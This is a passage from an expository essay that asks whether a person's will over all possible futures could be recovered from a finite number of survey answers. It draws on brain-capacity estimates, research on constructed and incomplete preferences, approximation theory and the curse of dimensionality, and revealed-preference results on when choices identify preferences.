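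To estimate how long this description might be, we can use Zheng and Meister's upper bound on the brain's storage, which they calculate from its synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and Zheng and Meister allow 5 bits for the strength of each, enough to distinguish 32 strengths, for a total of 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. The 5 bits come from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, who studied tissue from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. They looked for places where one nerve fibre connects twice to the same branch of another neuron. Two such synapses have the same history of activity, so any difference in their size indicates how imprecisely a synapse stores its strength.

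Zheng and Meister think the true amount is much smaller, because the information has to come from the genome or from experience. The genome can supply at most 6 × 10⁹ bits. A person who absorbed 10 bits per second for 100 years would add about 3 × 10¹⁰, for a total of 3.6 × 10¹⁰. *Cellular computation and cognition* counts possible wiring patterns instead. If any of the 10¹⁰ neurons in the cortex could connect to any other, the wiring could store 10²⁰ bits, though the paper says many of these connections are probably impossible. If each neuron could make or break connections with only ten others, the wiring could store 10¹¹ bits.

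| What the estimate counts | Bits | Time to convey at 10 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Genome plus 100 years of experience | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ | 114 years |
| Ten changeable connections per neuron | 10¹¹ | 320 years |
| Strength of every synapse | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 million years |
| Every possible connection in the cortex | 10²⁰ | 320 billion years |

All four estimates exceed the 25 billion bits that a person's behaviour could carry in 80 years. By the synapse estimate, the description is 20,000 times too long. By the lowest estimate, it is only 1.4 times too long, and an observer could read the genome from a saliva sample instead of from behaviour. But the lowest estimate assumes that the brain is not also shaped by other things, such as chance events during its growth or learning that bypasses conscious perception. Zheng and Meister reply that nobody has made a convincing proposal for how such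 learning would work.

These are also estimates of what a brain can hold, and a complete description of a person's will could be far shorter. Bashir's brain stores how to ride a bicycle and what his first teacher looked like, and much of this may never affect his judgment of any item. Nobody has measured how much shorter the description of his will could be, so it is unclear whether a lifetime of behaviour could convey it.

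If rows do have short descriptions, and especially if different people's descriptions overlap, an observer may need far fewer answers than there are entries. Methods for filling in missing answers rely on this. Konya and colleagues therefore can't establish that the will is unknowable just by showing that the list of items is endless. They would also need to show that no description short enough for behaviour to convey could generate the answers.

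### A matrix that changes while people fill it in

The matrix constantly gains and loses rows while people answer, though all the calculations so far assume it stays the same. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, puts births in 2026 at 132.5 million and deaths at 63.6 million, or about four new rows and two lost rows every second. Konya and colleagues count only living people, although they regard the status of the dead as an open question, so each death also removes the answers that person had given.

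In their scenario, each newborn will eventually contribute an item as well. At the present birth rate, that would mean 132.5 million new items a year, each taking everyone else ten seconds to answer. Every year would therefore add 42 years of work for each person. People who answered day and night would get through only 2.4% of the new items and none of the old ones, so they would fall further behind even with unlimited lifespans.

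Changes of mind set another limit. Suppose, for illustration, that each of Carmen's entries has a 5% chance of changing in any given year and that entries never change back. If she answers nonstop, she adds 3.2 million answers a year. Once she has 63 million answers that are still correct, about 3.2 million of them go out of date each year, as many as she adds. However long she lives, she can never have more than 63 million correct answers, or 0.8% of a row of 8 billion.

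For a single town these effects are much smaller. One person could vote on all 3,940 ideas from Bowling Green in 11 hours, and voting was open for only 33 days. Few people change their minds about a bus route in that time. New ideas are a bigger problem, because residents keep posting them while others vote. Gelauff found that only about 8.5% of participants came back for a second session. Most people who vote on the first day therefore never see an idea posted in the second week, and their opinion of it can't be inferred from their missing answers.

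A collective result can also change as more answers come in, even if nobody changes their mind. On Community Notes, a note becomes publicly visible once enough raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that 30.2% of the 43,782 notes that had become visible later lost that status.

The worldwide record that Konya and colleagues propose would run for decades, so its organisers would have to divide people's time between new items and old ones. Asking everyone the same 100 items each year would take about 17 minutes per person. This would keep the answers to those items up to date but leave less time for the rest of the list.

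## Whether people have a will about things they have never considered

The calculations so far treat every blank in the Will matrix as an unrecorded value, but some blanks may have no value. Suppose someone adds the item "The market hall becomes a data centre", which Carmen has never thought about. By Hobbes's definition, she has no will on the matter until she deliberates. By the wider definition of Konya and colleagues, which covers what she would do "in all scenarios", her entry already exists and is a claim about what she would decide if she thought about the data centre.

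The argument needs the wider definition, so it depends on whether such claims have definite answers. Sometimes they plausibly do. Konya and colleagues give the example of someone who agrees that dogs are man's best friend and that people's friends should not be harmed. That person would probably agree that dogs should not be harmed. The data centre is a harder case, because it might bring the town money but take away a meeting place, and Carmen has never had to weigh one against the other.

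### Answers that exist before the question

A pocket calculator doesn't store a list of sums, but there is a fact about what it would display if it added any two numbers. Carmen may likewise be disposed to answer any item in a particular way without having stored the answer.

Vinding's *Is AI Alignment Possible?* argues against this view, partly on the grounds that no brain holds enough information to specify solutions to all future moral dilemmas. This argument fails because one short rule can settle endless cases, as Bashir's wish about the market hall did.

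Vinding's other, stronger argument is that a little new information can reverse a person's view. Vinding, for example, changed from a classical utilitarian to a negative utilitarian, who gives priority to reducing suffering, after encountering a modest number of unfamiliar arguments. An observer with near-perfect knowledge of someone's brain today would therefore still have to guess that person's verdict on a future case. Vinding compares this to predicting what you will want for dinner in twenty years, made from ingredients that nobody has invented yet.

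A defender of dispositions can reply that a person's verdict depends on both their brain and what it encounters, so there is an answer once somebody specifies the encounter. But Carmen then has many dispositions about the data centre, one for each way the question could reach her. If they all give the same answer, one entry can represent them all. But if she would say yes after reading about jobs and no after reading about noise, the definition doesn't determine which answer is her will.

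### Answers made during the asking

Many psychologists think people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began in 1971. Participants choose between a safer bet, such as an 80% chance of $10, and a riskier one, such as a 20% chance of $40. They also state the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Typically, many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, and far fewer do the reverse. If their preferences were fixed and the measurements exact, both methods would rank the bets the same way.

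*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reviews a similar result from Amos Tversky and colleagues. When 104 people chose between two options that differed on two criteria, 48% picked a particular one. Another 170 people instead filled in a missing value to make the two options equally good, and only 12% of their answers favoured that same option. A website that asks people to choose could therefore fill a column of the Will matrix quite differently from one that asks them to set a slider.

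Noise might explain some of these gaps. Suppose 100 people all mildly prefer the safer bet. Each chooses it 90% of the time, but pricing is harder, so each prices it higher only 60% of the time. About 90 people will choose the safer bet and about 60 will price it higher, although nobody's preference has changed. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) build a model on this idea in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. Under the model's basic assumptions, stable preferences rule out only that the same person favours the safer bet more than half the time by one method and less than half the time by the other.

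One reanalysis of 323 experiments from the earlier literature and 424 from two recent projects found that, even under its strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second clearly conflicted with stable preferences. The recent projects also collected choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a more sensitive test. It rejected stability in roughly 80% of 84 groups of data. However, these rejections could instead mean that the test's assumptions about noise are wrong, and the deviations had no consistent direction. The classic experiments are therefore weaker evidence for constructed preferences than their fame suggests, though the richer data still count against perfectly stable ones.

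People may answer a question without having a preference about it. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. He concluded that many respondents had no attitude to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such "non-attitudes" in the kind of ratings developers use to train chatbots. They found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

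Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one constructed preference, a person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the figures don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all answers. The classification also depends on their own judgment of which topics people could have real preferences about.

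Wording mattered too. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared 281 pairs of ratings, each by the same person for two requests with nearly the same meaning, and 16.7% of the pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. But the ratings covered only three pairs of requests, and the wordings were not exact paraphrases, so real differences in meaning may explain part of the gap.

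This inconsistency did not cancel out across people in these data, because the less consistent raters also judged requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests.

### How often people reverse a moral choice

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. In their larger study, 52 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the questions came up twice in every session. In one contested question, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent, while the second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependents. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Overall, 53% of answers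 favoured the first patient.

People gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on three questions where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three contested questions. Only five of the 52 people answered all six questions the same way every time. If someone gives one answer to a question 86% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, any two of their answers to it will conflict with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%, which a survey that asks only once can't detect.

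Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of the reversals. Participants could go back when a window prompted them to confirm each choice, but on the repeated questions they did so less than 2% of the time. On contested questions, they also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in the example above. People wavered most when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients similar priority. A stable preference with some noise would produce this pattern, because noise changes an answer more easily when the priorities are close. But preferences that people construct afresh from whatever comes to mind would also produce it, so we cannot tell which explanation is right by counting reversals.

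A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), looked for changes in how 404 people made decisions about kidney allocation over three to five sessions each. On average, they departed from their usual answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Some people relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't show whether these people were tired or had worked out what mattered to them.

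Both studies used hypothetical patients and covered only about two weeks. They also provide little evidence about the first time someone encounters a question, because by the second time that person has already considered it.

### Options that a person cannot rank

A third possibility is that Carmen thinks carefully about the data centre and still has no answer. Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) develops the small-improvement argument. Suppose you compare a career as a lawyer with one as a philosopher and judge that neither is better. Now add $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. The improved legal career is better than the original one, but it may still not seem better than the philosophical one. If the two original careers were equal, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. So the original careers are not equal, even though neither is better.

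No set of numbers can reproduce these judgments. If the two careers have the same score, the extra $1,000 puts the legal career ahead. If their scores differ, one career already ranks higher without the extra money. Yet the scores that Konya and colleagues calculate from the Will matrix rank every pair of futures for each person, including pairs that the person cannot rank.

One objection is that either one career is better or the two are exactly equal, and you just don't know which is true. Chang replies with a case where ignorance is a less plausible explanation. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. It would be odd to insist that one of the drinks tastes better to you but you can't tell.

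Chang then argues that such options can still be compared. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one Chang calls Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. If a small change in one respect cannot make two comparable people incomparable, then Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Chang describes them as "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others, such as John Broome, think instead that "better" is vague in these cases. The dispute matters less for the Will matrix, because no single number is the right one under parity, incomparability or vagueness.

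The economist Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a theory of utility for such preferences, without assuming that people can compare every pair of options. Aumann imagines someone who prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the lottery to cocoa if the chances are reversed. This person will not name the chances at which cocoa and the lottery would be equally good. If coffee scores 0 and tea scores 1, the lotteries score 0.25 and 0.75, so any score for cocoa between those two fits. Cocoa could score 0.5, for example, but that would not mean the person is indifferent between cocoa and an even lottery. A higher score for one option also does not prove that the person prefers it.

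Several experiments suggest that gaps like this are common:

- Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, estimated people's preferences between gambles from their choices and paid them according to the estimate. They found that 39% of participants expressed incomplete preferences, which they could distinguish from indifference.
- In experiments with uncertain prospects, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) found that about half of the participants chose in ways that fit incomplete preferences but not complete ones.
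- *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports an experiment in which some participants could put off choosing. Most of those who did so departed from a full ranking mainly by deferring, rather than by contradicting themselves, and for most of them a model with incomplete preferences fitted better.

*Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026) reports a survey in which 2,050 Dutch adults compared their own lives with alternatives that differed in income, health and social relations. This is somewhat like asking what future they want. Of these adults, 26% answered "Don't know" at least once. They tended to do so early in the survey and to take longer over their answers, which suggests difficulty more than boredom. Burone and Decancq leave open whether these people faced an unfamiliar question, had not finished forming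 a preference, or were comparing things that cannot be ranked.

### What a blank entry means

If Carmen has no settled answer about the data centre, an observer who leaves her entry blank has missed nothing. If she has a partial answer, the accurate record is a range. Recovering her will exactly would then mean finding the ends of that range, and further evidence about her present will could not narrow it. In the town's decision about cars, Anna's 1 and Bashir's −1 cancel, so Carmen's 0.5 decides the total. If her will were instead a range from −0.3 to 0.5, the total would be the same range, and better surveys could not determine which plan wins.

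Someone could convert each range into a single number, but the choice of method affects the results. Burone and Decancq measured well-being by the income that, with perfect health and social relations, a person would find as good as their present life. Suppose this income is between €1,000 and €3,000 a month for one person and between €1,500 and €1,600 for another. The first person is worse off if we compare the lower ends, and the second is worse off if we compare the upper ends. In the Dutch data, only 42% of the people in the worst-off tenth by the lower ends were also in the worst-off tenth by the upper ends. Burone and Decancq proved that any measure meeting four plausible conditions must be a weighted average of the two ends. The conditions do not fix the weight, so whoever builds the measure has to make an ethical choice.

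Asking people for an opinion can also create one. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe elicitation as an intervention in how preferences form. They cite research showing that after people choose, they often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak. Clicking "agree" might therefore give Carmen a lasting opinion about the data centre. If she gave the same answer next month, that would not show that she held the opinion before anyone asked. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* also reports some evidence that people who had to choose every time learned their own preferences as they went, without any new information.

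On Hobbes's account this is not a distortion, because people form a will by deliberating. But organisers who choose the questions therefore also help decide which wills exist. If nobody ever asks Carmen about the data centre, a predicted entry describes a will she might never form.

### A distribution as the target

One reply is that each cell of the matrix could store the probability that Carmen would give each answer under specified conditions, rather than a single answer. Even if she constructs her answer on the spot, it could still be a fact that she would agree 75% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, and that a 75% tendency is a weak preference that a system can reasonably use.

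They also point out that the probabilities leave out people's reasons. Someone who is torn about the data centre and someone who answers at random may both agree half the time, though only the first has reasons that a planner should consider. The probabilities also depend on wording. If Carmen would agree 90% of the time when the question mentions jobs and 30% when it mentions noise, an even mix of the two wordings gives 60%, while using the first wording four times out of five gives 78%. Each figure is correct for its own mix, and Carmen's answers cannot show which mix to use.

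The conditions that Konya and colleagues set for sensing the will still leave someone to decide what information people receive, how long they think, whether they talk to others first, and whether they may answer "don't know". Kanwal and Tran add that hunger and other bodily states alter what people want, and that people who plan to wait for a larger reward often take a smaller one when the moment comes. The order in which people see statements also matters. The 28 statements in a typical first session on Polis can appear in about 3 × 10²⁹ orders. Organisers can shuffle them, but the target then becomes an average over orders, most of which Carmen will never see.

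Some of these decisions are ethical. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier moral choices, the later ones, some combination, or neither. They think it depends on whether the person has learned something or is just tired. With "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky moves toward requiring full information by asking what people would want if they knew more. This requirement may be less neutral than it sounds, because Vinding's change of mind suggests that the verdict can depend on which arguments a person has heard.

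Even under fixed conditions, measuring the probabilities takes much longer than recording single answers. Estimating a 75% tendency to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, requires about 72 independent answers. At ten seconds each, that is 12 minutes for one entry, and a row of 8 billion items would take nearly 2,500 lifetimes instead of 34. Carmen's answers also wouldn't be independent, since she would remember the question and might settle on a view. Organisers can avoid this repetition for a group by randomly assigning people different wordings, which shows how the wording shifts the average. But each person then answers only once, so the method doesn't reveal how any individual would have answered a different wording.

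## What finitely many choices establish about one person

Suppose Bashir is an ideal respondent. He has one definite answer to every question, gives it accurately whenever an interviewer asks, and never changes his mind. Any gap in the interviewer's knowledge of him is then due only to the number of answers being finite.

### Items with nothing to connect them

Suppose the interviewer has asked Bashir about a thousand items, but not about "The river has a footbridge", and assumes nothing about how his entries relate to one another. Then two versions of Bashir could give the same thousand answers while having different footbridge entries, 1 for one version and −1 for the other. Any method of estimating the entry from those answers gives the same figure, x, for both. That figure is off by 1 − x for the first version and by 1 + x for the second. These errors add up to 2, so at least one is 1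 or more.

Guessing 0 without asking Bashir anything already guarantees an error of at most 1, so his thousand answers do not improve the guarantee for the footbridge. Choosing each question based on earlier answers does not help, because both versions give the same answers and would get the same questions. Estimating at random does not help either, since the average errors for the two versions still add up to at least 2. The argument holds for any number of answers as long as one item remains unasked, and it rules out approximate as well as exact recovery.

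If every entry in a person's row is yes or no, each unanswered item doubles the number of possible rows that fit the answers given. A person who answered one item every ten seconds for 80 years would give about 250 million answers. If there were 8 billion items, about 7.75 billion would remain unanswered, and roughly 2 to the power of 7.75 billion rows would still be possible.

This is the strongest support for the conclusion of Konya and colleagues, but it assumes that a person's wants are unrelated to one another, which hardly anyone would accept. If Bashir wants the market hall to stand in 2030, he probably wants it to stand in 2031 too. An interviewer who may assume such connections can learn more from the same number of choices, and how much more depends on the connections.

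### Similar items, similar entries

A modest assumption is that similar items have similar entries. Let an item be the share of the town centre closed to cars, from 0 to 1, and suppose Bashir's entry never changes by more than the share does. Going from a quarter to a half can then change his entry by at most 0.25. Mathematicians call functions with a bounded rate of change Lipschitz functions. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) surveys how well anyone can reconstruct a function from finitely many of its values, and uses Lipschitz functions as its opening example.

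Suppose Bashir's entry is 0.2 for closing a quarter of the centre and −0.1 for closing three quarters. For closing half, the first answer limits his entry to between −0.05 and 0.45, and the second limits it to between −0.35 and 0.15, so it must be between −0.05 and 0.15. The midpoint, 0.05, is off by at most 0.1. For closing nothing, the two answers limit his entry only to between −0.05 and 0.45, so the midpoint, 0.2, could be off by as much as 0.25.

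No method can guarantee a smaller error than the midpoint does, and the midpoint is never off by more than the distance to the nearest item the interviewer asked about. Bashir's answers are least informative when they are all 0. His entry for any other item could then be either plus or minus its distance from the nearest item asked about. Krieg and Ullrich call the function that gives these distances a fooling function, because no method that uses those questions can distinguish it from its negative.

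The interviewer should therefore leave no large gaps. With m questions, the best plan is to divide the scale into m equal parts and ask about the middle of each, which gives a worst-case error of 1/(2m). Two questions guarantee an error of at most 0.25, and fifty guarantee 0.01. Some gap always remains, so the interviewer can't recover the value exactly, but can approximate it in less than ten minutes.

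### Why the number of features matters

Real proposals differ in many features at once, such as bus fares, taxes, building heights and opening hours. An item with d features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, is a point in a d-dimensional cube. Suppose Bashir's entry changes between any two items by at most the largest difference in any single feature. This is a generous assumption, because changing every feature by 0.1 can then change his entry by at most 0.1.

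If the interviewer divides each feature into m parts, the cube splits into m^d small cubes. Asking about the centre of each small cube still gives a worst-case error of 1/(2m), but takes m^d questions. In *Making good grids*, LaValle (2020) calls this arrangement a Sukharev grid and reports that no other placement of the same number of points makes the largest gap smaller. The table shows what 250 million answers can guarantee.

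| Features, d | Parts per feature, m | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 million | 0.000000002 |
| 3 | 629 | 0.0008 |
| 5 | 47 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.083 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 |

With 100 features, a lifetime of 250 million answers leaves the same error as a single question about the centre of the cube. The cube has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, or about 10³⁰, which are the items whose features are all at one extreme or the other. Any two corners differ by 1 in at least one feature, so a question can be closer than 0.5 to at most one corner. After 250 million questions, almost all the corners are therefore still at least 0.5 from every question.

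The same thing happens with as few as 28 features, since 2²⁸ is about 268 million. If all 8 billion people had the same will and divided the questions among themselves for a lifetime, they could get below 0.5 only if there were 60 features or fewer.

With 100 features, a lifetime of questions leaves most items uncovered even if we set the corners aside as unusual cases. Zhigljavsky and Noonan (2020), in *Covering of High-Dimensional Cubes and Quantization*, advise against trying to cover the corners. They aim to cover 90% or 95% of a cube, and find that this works better when the points stay somewhat closer to the centre. The items within 0.4 of a given question on every feature make up at most 0.8¹⁰⁰ of the cube, or about 2 in 10 billion. A lifetime of questions therefore covers at most 5% of all items to within 0.4, so at least 95% differ from every question by more than 0.4 on at least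 one feature.

Information-based complexity is the theory of such limits. It concerns how many measurements are needed to guarantee a given error for every function in some class. It doesn't count the computation needed to produce the estimate, so a faster computer or a better algorithm can't get around its lower bounds. Krieg and Ullrich trace the field to work by Bakhvalov in 1959, which Traub and Woźniakowski later developed into a general theory, and they list questionnaires among the possible sources of data.

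Bashir would have to answer 3^d questions to guarantee an error of at most 0.2, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is 3.5 billion questions, or about 14 lifetimes of answering, and with 100 it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Researchers call this exponential growth in the number of measurements required the curse of dimensionality.

### Ways around the curse

Assuming that the will is smoother does not necessarily reduce the number of answers needed. Krieg and Ullrich describe a class of functions that have derivatives of every order, none larger than 1. For an even number of features d, getting the worst-case error below 1 for this class takes at least 2^(d/2) answers. With 100 features, that is about 4.5 million lifetimes of answers just to improve on the worst-case error of always guessing 0. Some other definitions of smoothness require fewer answers.

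Adapting the questions to earlier answers does not help with the grid problem either. If Bashir answers 0 every time, an adaptive interviewer asks a single list of questions that could have been written beforehand. The general theorem requires the class of possible wills to be convex and symmetric, meaning that averaging two possible wills, or changing the sign of every entry in one, gives another possible will.

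Questions that adapt to earlier answers are much better than fixed ones for finding the point where someone changes sides. Suppose Bashir supports small car-free zones, opposes large ones, and likes each extension less than the last. If zone size is measured from 0 to 1, ten questions fixed in advance can locate the size where he changes sides to within 0.045. An interviewer who asks ten questions, each about the midpoint of the remaining range, can locate it to within 0.0005.

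Choosing items at random helps if the interviewer only needs Bashir's average entry. With 100 features, a fixed list of 250 million questions cannot guarantee an estimate within 0.1 of this average. But the average of his answers to 10,000 randomly chosen items will typically be within about 0.01 of it, however many features there are. Randomness helps much less with estimating every entry. For the very smooth class above, the number of questions needed still grows at least exponentially with the number of features, even with random questions.

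Knowing something about the structure of the will helps most. Suppose Bashir judges each of 100 features separately, so that his opinion of free buses does not depend on whether there are cars in the centre. The interviewer asks about an item with every feature at its middle value, then changes one feature at a time to each of two other values. These answers let the interviewer calculate Bashir's entry at every point of the grid with three parts per feature. Every other item is within 1/6 of one of those points.

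| What Bashir's will allows | Questions | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature counts separately | 201 | 34 minutes |
| Pairs of features can interact | 20,001 | 56 hours |
| Groups of three can interact | 1,313,601 | 152 days |
| Any features can interact | 3¹⁰⁰ | 10⁴¹ years |

The guaranteed error is the same in all four rows, about 0.17. Krieg and Ullrich discuss several other helpful structures, including wills in which most features matter little and wills that depend only on one weighted sum of the features. They point out that people cannot choose these properties in practice, because the problem determines them. Assuming such a structure reduces the number of questions needed, but that is no evidence that Bashir really thinks this way.

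The short questionnaires also depend heavily on his answers being exact. In the first row, calculating one grid entry can involve adding 100 answers and subtracting the middle answer 99 times. If each answer is off by 0.01, the result could be off by almost 2, the full width of the scale.

### What purchases reveal

People rarely put exact numbers on what they want. More often they choose one option over another, which shows only that they like the chosen one at least as much. Economists have studied what they can infer from such choices since Paul Samuelson's work in 1938, mostly using purchases.

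Suppose a bus ride costs €1 and a meal at the market costs €2. Anna has €12 and buys 4 rides and 4 meals. She could have afforded 6 rides and 3 meals, so she does not like that combination better. But 8 rides and 3 meals would have cost €14, so her purchase doesn't show whether she would prefer them. Later, meals cost €3, Anna has €17, and she buys 8 rides and 3 meals. This shows that she prefers them to her old combination, which would have cost only €16. Her two purchases still don't show how she ranks 2 rides and 6 meals against 4 of each, because 2 rides and 6 meals would have cost €14 the first time and €20 the second, more than she had on either occasion.

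In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed that a finite list of purchases fits some stable preference only if it contains no loop in which Anna buys one combination of goods, A, when she could afford B, buys B when she could afford C, and so on back to A. A loop counts only if at least one rejected combination cost less than what she bought instead. If there is no such loop, Afriat's method constructs a utility function, which scores each combination in a way that accounts for every purchase.

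The method always produces a concave utility function, one in which additional purchases tend to add less and less. Any purchases that fit a preference therefore also fit a concave utility function, so they can never show that Anna's utility is not concave. If her purchases pass Afriat's test, at least one preference fits them, and usually many do. In 1982 Hal Varian used Afriat's results to work out what a person's purchases imply about their preferences and to bound the set of preferences that fit.

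Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis recount this history in *Identification of preferences, demand and equilibrium with finite data* (2020), then describe Andreu Mas-Colell's 1978 result. Mas-Colell imagined observing purchases at more and more prices, until the observations came arbitrarily close to every possible case. He showed that under certain conditions, including a limit on how abruptly purchases respond to income, any series of preferences that fits the growing data converges to the one preference behind the purchases.

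Votes between two items need their own theory because, as *Preference Identification* (2018) points out, purchases within a budget cannot in general reproduce every comparison between two options.

### When estimates converge

The final version of that paper, by Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, gives conditions under which choices between pairs of options are enough. An experimenter presents one pair after another, and the subject picks one option from each. The experimenter also decides in advance on a class of preferences that the subject might have. The main conditions are:

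- Preferences are complete and continuous. Bashir can compare any two options, which excludes cases like the coffee and the tea. If he strictly prefers one option to another, he still does so after a small enough change to either.
- Preferences are locally strict. If Bashir likes x at least as much as y, then as close as you like to x and y there is another pair in which he strictly prefers the first option.
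- The class of preferences is closed. If a series of preferences from the class converges, its limit also belongs to the class.
- The questions cover the options densely. They eventually include options arbitrarily close to every possible one, and the experimenter eventually asks about every pair of the options used.

Bashir's views on the market hall violate local strictness. He does not care what happens to it after 2100, so he is indifferent between all later demolition dates, and small changes to any two of those dates would not make him prefer one to the other. Unless we assume local strictness, choices cannot rule out that a person is indifferent between all options, because such a person could have made any series of choices.

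Chambers and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the estimates converge to the subject's true preference. This holds whichever preference in the class the experimenter picks after each question, as long as it fits the answers so far.

The estimates can go wrong if the class of preferences is not closed, even when every other condition holds. In their example, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, which we can again read as shares of the town centre closed to cars. Anna always prefers the larger share. The experimenter allows every locally strict preference and never happens to ask about 0.

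Suppose the smallest share Anna has been asked about so far is 0.02. The experimenter could pick a preference whose score starts at 1 for a share of 0, falls to 0 at a share of 0.01, and then rises steadily back to 1 at a share of 1. This preference fits all of Anna's answers, because its score rises throughout the range she was asked about. But it ranks closing nothing as high as closing everything, while Anna likes closing nothing least.

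If a later question includes 0.005, the experimenter can move the low point to 0.001, and so on. In the formula used by Chambers and colleagues, the score is 1 − kx up to x = 1/k and (kx − 1)/(k − 1) after that, and k grows with the data. Every estimate fits its finite set of answers, and the estimates converge, but in the limit closing nothing is exactly as good as closing any other share. The limit is therefore not locally strict, even though every estimate is.

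Adding a question about 0 would fix this example, but not the general problem. In the *Supplement to "Recovering Preferences from Finite Data"* (2021), Chambers and colleagues construct preferences that fluctuate wildly between the options asked about. If the experimenter has asked about 0.4 and 0.7 but nothing in between, the fitted score might rise to 1 at 0.5 and fall to −1 at 0.6, while the scores for 0.4 and 0.7 stay in the order Anna gave. With more questions, the spikes move closer together, and the estimates converge to complete indifference whatever Anna's true preference is.

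Yet if the experimenter could see Anna's answers to the entire endless series of questions, only her true preference would fit them. Her preference is therefore identified, even though an estimate can fit any finite number of her answers perfectly and still be far from it.

### Exact answers about particular pairs

Some classes of preferences are closed and so avoid the problem. Chambers and colleagues show that one such class consists of preferences in which more of everything is always better and a mild consistency condition holds. With this kind of assumption, finitely many choices can determine exactly how a person would answer some questions they were never asked.

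Suppose Bashir wants both more parkland and more frequent buses, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. An interviewer wants to know whether he prefers plan A, with 0.7 for parks and 0.3 for buses, to plan B, with 0.4 and 0.5. Bashir has already chosen a plan with 0.65 and 0.25 over one with 0.45 and 0.55. Plan A is better on both features than the plan he chose, and plan B is worse on both than the plan he rejected. He must therefore prefer A to B, although nobody asked him about either plan.

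Kübler and colleagues prove that any strict preference between two such options eventually becomes certain in this way, if preferences are continuous and more is always better. They also show that a finite number of choices can settle all but an arbitrarily small share of pairs. The interviewer can tell when a pair is settled but cannot always know in advance how long that will take. If Bashir only slightly prefers A to B, the interviewer needs a question that fits very precisely between them, and if he is indifferent, no question will settle the pair.

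The assumption that more is better is reasonable for groceries and money but harder to justify for wills about the future, since Anna and Bashir disagree even about whether closing streets is an improvement. The interviewer would first have to find out whether each person wants more or less of every feature, and Bashir may like some change only up to a point.

Recovering the order of Bashir's preferences would also not determine the numbers in his row of the Will matrix, because scores of x, x/2 and x/3 all rank the options identically. *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that estimates of a utility function can go wrong even when the estimated preferences converge to the correct ones. The paper also proves that recovery works for several standard models of choice between uncertain amounts of money, where everyone can agree that a larger payment is better.

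### Mistakes and the number of questions

If Bashir sometimes picks the wrong option, there may be no preference in the class that fits all his choices. Chambers and colleagues then use the preference that contradicts the fewest of them. If one candidate contradicts 130 of his 1,000 choices and another contradicts 90, they choose the second. They prove that, for any desired level of accuracy, the probability that the estimate reaches it approaches 1 as the number of choices grows.

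The experimenter does not need to know how often Bashir makes mistakes, as long as Bashir is more likely to pick the option he prefers than the other one in every pair he isn't indifferent about. The conditions on preferences still apply, and the experimenter must draw the options independently at random, in a way that could produce options from any part of the range and almost never produces a tie.

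The number of questions needed depends on how flexible the class is. One measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of questions for which every combination of answers is possible. Suppose Bashir scores a plan by multiplying its amount of parkland and its number of buses by fixed weights, which may be positive or negative, and adding the results. The interviewer asks him to compare a plan with three others: one with less parkland, one with fewer buses, and one with both reductions.

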